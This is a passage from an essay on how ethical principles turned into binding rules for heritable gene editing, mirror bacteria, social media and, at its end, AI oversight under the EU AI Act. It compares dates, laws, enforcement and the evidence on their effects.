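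That same month, He Jiankui and his colleagues published five ethical principles for such work in *The CRISPR Journal*. One allowed editing only against serious disease and never for vanity. The journal later retracted the article because He's team had not disclosed the experiment. The episode illustrates the complaint that principles are too vague, since a man who had broken many of his field's rules could write a respectable list of principles and believe he was following it.

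A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019 to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China's health ministry had forbidden implanting edited embryos since 2003, but no criminal law specifically banned it, so the court convicted the three of practising medicine illegally. It also found that they had forged ethical approval documents. China made implanting edited embryos a crime from March 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

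These dates do not fit the claim that ethics lags behind technology. The principle was older than the tool He used, and more than twenty years old when he broke it. But the country where he worked was late to pass a specific criminal law. Informal restraint also failed. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public.

### Moratorium or pathway

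Almost all scientists condemned He Jiankui but disagreed about what to do next. In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 others, including Charpentier and Paul Berg, proposed a global moratorium in *Nature*. Each country would promise to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. Afterwards a country could approve a particular use if it announced its plan, spent perhaps two years discussing the plan with other countries, judged the use justified, and found broad consensus among its own people.

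In September 2020, an international commission convened by the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society said that nobody should try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo yet, but set out what evidence a first attempt would need. The first patients would be couples likely to pass on a serious single-gene disease who had little or no chance of having a healthy biological child by other means. Few couples fit that description, because most people who carry such a disease can have a clinic test their embryos and implant one that doesn't have it.

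In the short run, a pathway and a moratorium forbid the same things. Supporters of a pathway argue that a ban without criteria drives the work to places that have no rules and offers nothing to the few couples who need it. Supporters of a moratorium reply that published criteria tempt people to claim they have met them. He Jiankui's case is some evidence for this, since he took encouragement from a 2017 report in which the American academies said that trials might be permissible under strict conditions, although his experiment met hardly any of them.

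In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy, joined by a trade group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year halt to heritable human gene editing. Their members treat living patients with changes that are not passed on to children. They have little to gain from edited embryos and could lose public trust if another experiment went wrong, so they give up less by holding back than a fertility company would.

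### Where embryo editing stands

A 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that explicitly allowed it. Japan has since moved from guidelines to law, with its parliament passing an act on 17 July 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). The act bans placing an edited embryo in the womb of a woman or an animal to produce a child, and sets penalties for doing so, according to the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata (2026). The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that the act was not yet in force in early November, when the government was asking for comments on revisions to five sets of research guidelines that would accompany it.

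The American ban is more fragile because Congress has to renew it every year. Since late 2015, a clause in its yearly spending laws has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can legally run a trial without the agency's permission, so the clause works as a ban.

Companies are preparing for the ban to lapse or for another country to allow the work. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million. Origin Genomics, a New York startup, is using cells to test its method for repairing defective genes. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies*, reports that the company aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Success would help meet the safety condition set in 2015,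 but laboratory results could not establish the broad social consensus that was also required.

Basic research on embryo editing continues, and most of the laws allow it. One recent study used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, to work out what a gene called NANOG does in early human embryos. Nature's Japanese site presents the study as showing how useful the technique is for understanding human development. Although such research produces no babies, it makes producing a gene-edited baby easier for anyone who later decides to break the ban.

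### What would count as broad societal consensus

The summit's phrase doesn't specify which society has to agree, how large a majority it needs or who decides whether that majority exists. Lander and his colleagues wrote that consensus meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and that each national government would have to judge whether its people had reached it, as governments do on other difficult social questions. They didn't say what standard governments should use to make that judgment.

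Polls can't supply the standard, because the answer depends too much on the question. In 2019 and 2020 the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 20 places around the world. A median of 63% called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, yet a median of 70% thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would be born with. Only a median of 14% approved of making a baby more intelligent. An opponent of embryo editing and a company that wants to offer it could both cite this survey as evidence of a consensus.

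Two governments could both accept the 2015 statement and still adopt opposite laws, depending on which society they think must reach consensus. If it is humanity as a whole, a few large countries with religious objections could withhold consensus forever, which would amount to a permanent ban. If it is one nation, a single supportive parliament could meet the condition, and couples from anywhere else could travel there.

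Britain comes closest to a working example. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, contain a small amount of DNA that mothers pass on, and faults in it can kill children. Doctors can avoid this by using a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, which daughters born this way may pass on to their own children. The British regulator spent several years reviewing the science and consulting the public. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords also approved it. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle had reported eight babies born through the treatment.

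Many people, including the Catholic bishops, still objected, so this was not consensus in the ordinary sense. But anyone can check whether a legislature has voted for one named treatment after a public inquiry, and that is probably the most a democracy can offer. The children who would inherit the changes still have no say. Opinion can also move back, as it recently has among Republicans on same-sex marriage. Since a family could not easily remove an edited gene from its descendants, there is good reason to ask for more than a bare majority.

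### The warning about mirror bacteria

Scientists warned about mirror bacteria before anyone had made one. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite form. In theory, it would live and multiply much as an ordinary bacterium does.

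According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first raised the danger in 1992, also in *Science*. They noted that normal life could not attack mirror organisms, and asked anyone hoping to make them to consider this before starting. Funders took little notice, and as late as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that wanted to build mirror cells and use them safely. Chinese and European funders supported related projects.

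The specific call for restraint came in December 2024 with *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024). Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and some had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them recall in Think Global Health. Kate Adamala had tried to make a mirror cell, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Most of the scientists were sceptical at first. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the geneticist George Church told *WIRED* in 2010 that mirror germs could not infect people, and he later signed the warning. People who argue against their own research deserve a hearing, and Church's change of mind suggests that no one had checked the earlier, reassuring view very thoroughly.

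The authors judged the danger extreme because many natural defences depend on the shapes of molecules. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that mirror bacteria might escape both immune systems and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria. Most existing antibiotics would not work on them. The bacteria might infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. Doctors might eventually develop treatments for people, but nobody could treat every threatened species in the wild.

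"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" (2024) concludes that nobody should create mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build them, as the stronger versions of the precautionary principle do. The 1975 Asilomar conference accepted weakened bacteria as a safeguard, but the 2024 paper opposes creating even mirror organisms with built-in safeguards, because a single failure might be impossible to reverse.

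Nobody can test the central claim directly without making a mirror bacterium. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, suggest that few antibiotics would work against one. Ireland notes that the evidence on immune systems is less certain, partly because some of the sugar molecules they use to distinguish the body's own cells from invaders already differ in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, wants laboratories to check this with experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror cell. If immune systems coped well, the case for a ban would be much weaker, though the ecological danger would remain.

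Some critics think the statement was too easy to make. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes a physician who called it "virtue signalling" and another critic who thought that focusing on a threat decades away let scientists avoid awkward questions about dangerous virus research today. The charge is partly fair, since scientists give up little by renouncing something they can't yet do. But the same critics would presumably have objected if biologists had waited until they could. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist also quoted there, agrees that the danger lies in the future but expects it in about five years.

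### Where to draw the line

Scientists and officials have discussed mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, among other places, and planned another meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026. Participants at the Asilomar fiftieth-anniversary conference in February 2025 signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The committee is advisory, so neither this recommendation nor its 2015 call for a halt to heritable editing binds UNESCO's member states.

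Hardly anyone defends building a mirror bacterium, but people disagree about the steps before it. Mirror-image molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and WHO does not regard them as a focus of concern. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a summary of an expert discussion in January 2025, likewise calls for regulators to distinguish such components from anything that can reproduce itself.

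The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. It could make mirror medicines without any living cell, but it could also bring scientists a good deal closer to making a mirror bacterium. WHO reports that some scientists regard mirror ribosomes as a red line. Fady would prefer that nobody made them, but says he could accept them if researchers were certain never to put one into a cell. Others in medicine and biotechnology fear that such limits would stifle useful work.

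Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, wants a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). A ban on mirror organisms alone would be very clear, but it would apply only to the last step, and anyone who had lawfully completed the earlier steps might need little time to take it. A line drawn earlier in the research would be safer but harder to word. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends setting international guardrails well before the capability exists, which favours an earlier line.

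Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, points out that artificial cells range from chemical mixtures that can't reproduce to cells with a full genome, so rules based only on fixed categories fit them badly. Tucholski would judge a system by its properties, intended use and setting. This criticism wouldn't apply to a ban on self-reproducing mirror cells, because the ability to reproduce is a property, but regulators would still need to decide what to do about a cell that can nearly reproduce.

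### From a warning to a funding rule

Funders acted first. Ireland reports that several in the United States refused to pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of research topics that could be misused. In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared an immediate moratorium even on work aimed directly at creating mirror life. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials thought self-regulation would be enough until she took them through plausible ways it could fail.

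A binding rule followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven ways. The first, enhancing an agent's harmful consequences, includes the "creation of mirror organisms", according to a footnote. Scientists who find that their federally funded work may fall under the ban must stop at once and tell their funder within 24 hours. Violators may lose their current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

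The footnote is clear about the finished organism but not about the steps towards it. The policy also prohibits work with a "substantial risk" of a banned result, and requires an independent panel to review work that could lead to one. Officials could interpret this wording broadly enough to cover mirror ribosomes, or decide that it doesn't cover them. Agencies had until mid-January 2027, 180 days after the policy came out, to issue detailed guidance and write the policy's terms into their grants.

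Privately funded research is the larger gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that federal biosafety policy generally doesn't cover it. The new policy requires institutions that take federal money to report any dangerous work they do with other funds, but it only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks. The policy states that stopping all such research would take further legislation. The NIH guidelines of 1976 generally didn't cover privately funded research either.

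Even so, biologists set the rule long before anyone could make mirror bacteria. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) found no research group known to be trying to make them. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) still expected in November that scientists would need another 10 to 30 years.

### Why some limits hold better than others

| Case | In use or in clear prospect | Principle stated | Binding rule | First enforced |
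|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1972–73 | July 1974 | June 1976, for NIH grants | By 1981 |
| Heritable gene editing | 2012–15 | 1997 | 1991 in Germany; 1999 under the Oviedo Convention; 2021 in Chinese criminal law | December 2019, under a general Chinese law on medical practice |
| Mirror bacteria | Funded projects by 2019; none yet built | General caution in 1992; specific call in December 2024 | July 2026, for US federal funding | No known case |

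In all three cases, biologists stated a principle soon after the danger became plain, so the objection that ethics comes too late has little force here. Binding rules also followed the principles quickly where one large funder paid for most of the work, taking about two years for recombinant DNA and nineteen months for mirror bacteria. Clear rules on heritable editing existed early, but not in the countries where they were needed.

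The number of people able to break the limit explains much of this. In 1974 the techniques were new, and the relatively few laboratories that had mastered them mostly depended on public grants. Building a mirror bacterium would take large investments and major advances, and many of the scientists best placed to try have signed the warning. Embryo editing needs only a fertility clinic and a competent molecular biologist, so He Jiankui could go ahead with a small team while the rest of his profession disapproved. Mirror life may also come within reach of more people. The UN board warned, in a passage that Ireland quotes, that continued progress could cut the cost and increase "the range of actors who might attempt" it.

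Commercial reward matters at least as much. Asilomar's pause lasted only seven months and ended in rules that let a profitable industry grow. Nobody asked those biologists to give up the technology permanently. Opponents of embryo editing want biologists to forgo it for at least some years, though prospective parents would pay a great deal for a healthy child, or for a taller or cleverer one if the law allowed it. A mirror bacterium has no comparable market. Its main use would be to produce mirror molecules, and the WHO thinks chemists could probably make enough of those without it.

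Precise wording explains less than one might expect about whether a limit holds. The forbidden act in embryo editing is easy to define, since a court can establish whether someone implanted an edited embryo, and the laws of China and Japan ban this in a sentence. But the condition for lifting the ban was vague. The condition is clearer for mirror bacteria, because experiments could at least provide evidence about whether the danger is real, but the steps leading up to the forbidden act are much harder to define. If a drug company came to depend on mirror ribosomes, it would have a commercial reason to support those steps, and the American policy would give it little reason to stop if it took no federal money.

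## Digital humanism and the late regulation of social media

Biologists gave up little by renouncing mirror bacteria, because nobody was making money from them. Social media companies, by contrast, already had billions of users in 2019, when a group made up mostly of computer scientists published a programme for what they called digital humanism, the view that people should shape digital technology to fit human values and stay responsible for what it does. Lawmakers were also late, and the strictest national rule, Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, took effect only in December 2025.

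### The Vienna Manifesto

In April 2019 more than 100 academics, officials, business people and campaigners met for two days in Vienna, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. A month later 32 authors, led by the computer scientist Hannes Werthner, published TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which more than 1,000 people have since signed.

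The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the founder of the Web, that "The system is failing". It blames monopolies, surveillance, the loss of privacy, and social media that spread extremism and sort users into "islands of disjoint truths".

Eleven principles follow. Digital technology should promote democracy and inclusion, and protect privacy and free speech. Governments should restrain the technology monopolies and, after broad public debate, pass laws to make software fair and accountable. People must keep making any decision that could affect human rights, with automated systems only supporting them. Most of the other principles concern research and education. Engineers, for instance, should accept that no technology is neutral.

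The principle about decisions is the most definite because it names who must decide, but it covers too much. Automated filters on a large platform delete millions of posts, and any deletion may affect someone's freedom of speech. Taken literally, the principle requires a person to judge every post, which no large platform could manage, but a looser reading would let a company comply by putting one manager in charge of the filter and changing nothing else.

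### Persons as authors of their acts

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and former German state minister for culture, and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld had already made a philosophical case for digital humanism in a 2018 German book. In the English edition, *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) argue that a person decides by weighing reasons, and that the result is not settled before she starts. That makes her the author of what she does, so others can fairly praise or blame her.

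A computer program moves from one state to the next by fixed rules, sometimes with an element of chance. Chance makes the program harder to predict, but it doesn't enable the program to deliberate. The program can simulate sympathy or moral judgement. Because it can't be responsible for a decision, people have to take that responsibility.

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld add that anyone who seriously believed software was conscious would have to give it rights and stop switching it off at will. They also object to software that decides by adding up benefits. Doctors must not let an injured motorcyclist die so that his organs can save several other patients, but a program that only maximised the number of survivors would not account for this.

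Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's most persuasive example is an ordinary insurance mistake. An employee misunderstood a customer and entered the wrong policy into the computer. The software put the contract into effect, took payments from the customer's account and, when he blocked them, sent letters threatening legal action. Everyone he spoke to agreed that it was a mistake, but it went on for weeks until he reached a person who could intervene. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that people should have a legal right to speak to a human being.

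### Is the contrast overdrawn?

Many philosophers would reject the sharp contrast between persons and machines. Compatibilists hold that a person is free if she can do what she wants, even if physical causes determined what she wants. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld acknowledge that this is the dominant view today. If it is right, human decisions may follow from earlier states just as a program's outputs do, and people may differ from machines mainly in complexity.

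They answer that people see themselves as choosing their own goals, not just the means to them, but people could be wrong about themselves. They also borrow Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could would already have it. But they hold that an unpredictable machine is still not free, and Popper's argument shows at most that humans are unpredictable.

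Post-humanists question whether there is a clear boundary between people and their tools. Prem's *Principles of digital humanism* (2024) examines the movement from a "critical post-humanist view". The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a well-known argument of this kind in 1998. They imagined a man with a failing memory who looks everything up in a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Similarly, if a judge always follows a computer's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, it is not quite accurate to say that a human made the decision.

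AI systems have also become better at imitating deliberation since 2018. A chatbot can set out reasons for and against an action and change its answer when a user objects. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would call this simulation too. But then no machine behaviour could count as evidence against their view, and their distinction would rest on inner experience, which no outsider can observe.

Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on winning this argument. Employers commonly have to pay for harm their staff do at work, even though the staff are responsible persons themselves. Parliaments could make companies liable for their software in the same way, whatever the software turns out to be. It is harder to ensure that the human decision-maker has any real control, because a clerk who approves hundreds of automated decisions a day is only nominally making them.

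### Twenty years of rules

Facebook started in 2004, YouTube in 2005 and Twitter in 2006. How late the ethics came depends on which principle one has in mind.

| Concern | In use | Principle stated | Binding rule | First enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data, EU | 2004–06 | By 1978 | 1995 directive; stronger regulation from May 2018 | By January 2019 under the new regulation |
| Platforms' wider effects, EU | 2004–06 | By 2019 | August 2023, for the largest platforms | December 2025 |
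| Minimum age of 16, Australia | 2004–06 | About 2023–24 | December 2025 | Lawsuits announced in October 2026 |

The principle of privacy was much older than the platforms. A French law of 1978 opened by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights or private life. It also barred courts from basing judgments of a person's behaviour on an automated profile, so France put part of the Vienna Manifesto's central principle into law 41 years before the manifesto was published.

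Early rules had little effect on how the platforms worked. Since 2000, American companies have needed a parent's consent to collect data from children under 13, and in 2006 the social network Xanga paid a $1 million penalty for breaking this rule. Most platforms responded by setting a minimum age of 13 and asking users their age, but many children lied about theirs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global turnover. France used it to fine Google €50 million in January 2019. The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children and elections. The EU issued its first fine under this law, €120 million against X (formerly Twitter), in December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook launched.

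Australia's parliament showed that legislatures can move quickly when it passed the age limit in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill. It gave the platforms a year to prepare. Other governments soon followed, mostly with bills and announcements. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain announced plans for a similar limit in June 2026 and that France's National Assembly had passed one for children under 15. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye to the list.

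Collingridge expected a technology's harms to be clear by the time it was hard to change. Social media is now hard to change, but researchers still disagree about how much it harms children. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and poor mental health. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study, found that adolescents who used social media for more than two hours a day had a higher risk of serious depressive symptoms a year later, especially at ages 12 and 13. Neither finding proves that social media causes poor mental health, so the age limit is a precaution.

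### What the Australian age limit has changed

Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15. By their own count, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*. Meta alone counted 1,536,000 removals from Facebook and Instagram in the first year, as The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports. Many children must have had several accounts, and a child who loses one can open another.

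Surveys of children show a much smaller change. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months afterwards. Its report *Early days, early insights* (2026) found that the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

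The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the law. Since children tend to use social media more as they get older, the real effect may have been slightly larger than these figures suggest.

Norms seemed to be shifting. The share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. But the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

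Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, who should be alike except that the law covers only the younger group. They followed 408 adolescents and found no clear difference. They estimated that the law changed the chance of daily use by about 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from 92 points lower to 83 points higher, which is too wide to rule out even very large effects in either direction. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 for the comparison, and they had planned the study to detect a difference of about 45 points. Two-thirds of the sample lived in one state, New South Wales.

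The simpler figures are more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. It barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds. The groups are small and differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the law slowed the usual rise.

Weak enforcement probably explains much of the disappointing result. A commentator quoted in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* said that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". In the regulator's survey, the most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Barnes and colleagues found that only 2% to 3% of under-16s had disguised their location or connection. They also point out that visits to pornographic sites in Britain fell by 30% to 50% after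 those sites had to check ages.

The wording of the law left room for this. It clearly states the minimum age and who must enforce it, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, but it requires companies to take only "reasonable steps". The regulator told platforms that asking users their age was not enough, yet in Barnes's study that was still the most common check. Stanciuc's *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026) reports that in October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced plans to sue over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. The courts may then have to decide which steps are reasonable.

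### Who brought the rules about

The EU adopted its data protection regulation three years before the Vienna Manifesto, so the manifesto can't have influenced it, but older humanist ideas did. In 1983 Germany's constitutional court derived a right to control one's personal information partly from human dignity, and the preamble to the EU regulation says that data processing should "serve mankind". But the reform faced heavy lobbying until 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance gave it new momentum.

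The manifesto came early enough to influence the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2020. *A Human-Centric Digital Manifesto for Europe* (2019), from the Open Society European Policy Institute and BEUC, used similar language in calling for platform regulation based on human rights. This shows that humanist arguments were circulating in Brussels, but not that lawmakers took any clause from them. Lawmakers also had scandals to respond to. In March 2018, before either manifesto appeared, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. While lawmakers were debating the act, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked internal research on the harm Instagram did to some teenage girls.

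The manifesto contributed to research funding in Vienna. The city's science fund, WWTF, has paid for research on digital humanism since 2020, and WWTF's *Digital Humanism* names the manifesto as part of the starting point. The fund's managing director was one of the manifesto's 32 authors.

Parents did the most to bring about Australia's age limit for social media. Bereaved families, a radio presenter and the country's largest newspaper group campaigned for it in 2024. The premier of South Australia took up the cause after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, a bestseller by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, and told him to act. Lawsuits played a smaller part. Dozens of American states drew attention to the issue by suing Meta in 2023, but no court forced Australia to legislate.

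Digital humanists could reasonably disagree about whether the Australian law follows their principles. A supporter could say that it puts children's welfare above profit and restrains powerful companies. An opponent could cite the principles on privacy, free speech and inclusion. A platform may have to check adults' faces or identity documents to keep children out. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that some critics of age limits accept that social media can be harmful but stress how much young people rely on it for contact and information. The manifesto also asks for laws based on broad public debate, and eight days is very little time for one.

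### Social media and existential risk

Social media matters to existential risk mainly because it affects how well societies reason and decide together, which they must do to control more dangerous technologies. It could not plausibly wipe out humanity by itself, but voters who can't agree on basic facts are less likely to support a treaty on nuclear weapons or AI that requires sacrifices. A government that expects its rivals' voters to be misinformed also has less reason to trust those rivals to keep such a treaty.

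The evidence that social media has damaged this ability is mixed. Before the 2018 American elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks. Those users became less polarised in their political views, but they also knew less about the news. During the 2020 election campaign, another team replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months and found no measurable change in polarisation. These experiments briefly changed individuals' habits, so they can't show what two decades of social media have done to a whole society.

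If the damage is real, the Digital Services Act is better suited to limiting it than a minimum age is, because it requires the largest platforms to assess their effects on elections and public debate. Australia's minimum-age law does not change the feeds of voting-age adults.

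## From AI ethics principles to the EU AI Act

Governments and researchers began writing principles for AI well before the most powerful systems existed, so AI ought to be an easier case than social media. The European Union turned some of those principles into the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. All the main texts include the principle that people must be able to oversee what an AI system does, and comparing how they word it shows how much vagueness a law can remove.

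### Human oversight in four declarations

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers, economists and philosophers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. The participants published 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of them supported. Under the sixteenth, humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Others call for planning against existential risks and for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves. Thousands of people signed the principles, and in 2018 California's legislature endorsed them in a nonbinding resolution. The sixteenth principle covers every decision and every AI system but doesn't specify which humans should choose, so a company could claim to follow it because its own managers had decided to let the software decide.

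The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and 42 governments signed them. Under these principles, "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active part in building or running an AI system, should provide safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", as appropriate to the context. This gave the duty to a specific but very large group and left each member to judge what its context required. The principles left out the earlier question of whether to delegate at all. A 2024 revision referred to human oversight instead of human determination. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the revision also extended the safeguards to misuse and to uses the makers never intended.

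A group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission had published guidelines a month before the OECD. They distinguish three degrees of human oversight: people can intervene in each decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or decide whether, when and how to use it. The experts wanted more testing for systems that people can oversee less. This made the guidelines more precise, but following them was voluntary. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, said he had helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He complained that other members had insisted on removing the term, and he called the result ethics washing.

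UNESCO's 193 member states, including China and Russia, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. They agreed that governments should make sure someone can always trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or legal entity. They also agreed that "as a rule" people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, but a government could call its autonomous weapons an exception to that rule.

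### Agreement on words

In 2019, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich found 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, most of them published after 2016. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. Human dignity, the central value of humanism, appeared in only 13.

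The documents agreed much less about what these words meant, why they mattered, who had to follow them and how to put them into practice. Transparency might require a company to publish its code, or only to tell customers that they were talking to a machine. Counting how often a word appears therefore overstates the agreement.

Even a fairly detailed code may not affect behaviour. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill of North Carolina State University tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 working developers eleven short stories, each ending in a moral choice. They told some participants to consider the code, but not the control group. The researchers found no effect on the choices.

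The experiment used imaginary decisions and a single reminder, and with 168 people it could have missed a small effect. It also couldn't show the effect of years of training or the threat of losing a job. But many organisations do little more than publish a code and ask staff to read it, and that is close to what the experiment tested.

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2019 that many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but that AI development lacks the supports that help medical principles influence doctors. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, whereas a developer's employer may profit at the user's expense. Doctors also have a long tradition of good practice and tested ways of applying principles to particular cases. They can lose their licences or be sued if they fail in their duties.

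The history of medicine supports him. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 made voluntary consent essential to experiments on people. American government doctors nevertheless went on studying untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, without telling them the truth, until a newspaper exposed the study in 1972. Congress passed a law on human research two years later. The principle had been clear for 25 years, but it did little to protect those men without an institution to enforce it.

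The media scholar Luke Munn went further in his 2022 article *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He argued that the principles are too contested to apply, that the industry and the universities that train its engineers largely ignore ethics, and that people who break the principles face no consequences. He thought the principles were worse than a waste of time because they drew money and attention away from more useful work, such as checking whether systems are accurate.

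### What principles can do

Principles can expose conflicts between values. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued in 2019 that lists of principles were too general to guide action, and that ethicists should concentrate on the tensions between them, such as the tension between fairness and privacy. To find out whether a hiring program discriminates against an ethnic minority, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which privacy law makes it hard to collect. The AI Act now lets a company use such data to find and correct bias if other data won't do, but the company must restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Legislators had to recognise the conflict before they could write this exception, though recognising it wasn't enough to settle it.

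Vague wording can also let people agree on principles when they would never agree on the reasons for them. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled that supporters of rival ideologies had agreed on a list of human rights in the late 1940s, on condition that nobody asked them why. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not legally binding, but it led to two treaties that took effect in 1976. UNESCO's text on AI may have a similar use, although 28 years would be a very long time to wait for binding rules.

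Munn's critics can point above all to the AI Act. Its preamble refers to the expert group's 2019 guidelines and lists the group's seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight, so those principles plainly reached the people who drafted the law. The ethicists supplied much of the list of things to protect, but not the legal means of protecting them. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius showed in 2021 that the Commission had borrowed much of its proposal from European product safety rules, which make manufacturers responsible for showing that a lift or a toy is safe before they sell it.

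### What the Act added

The Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams, judging creditworthiness or guiding surgical robots. For these, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.

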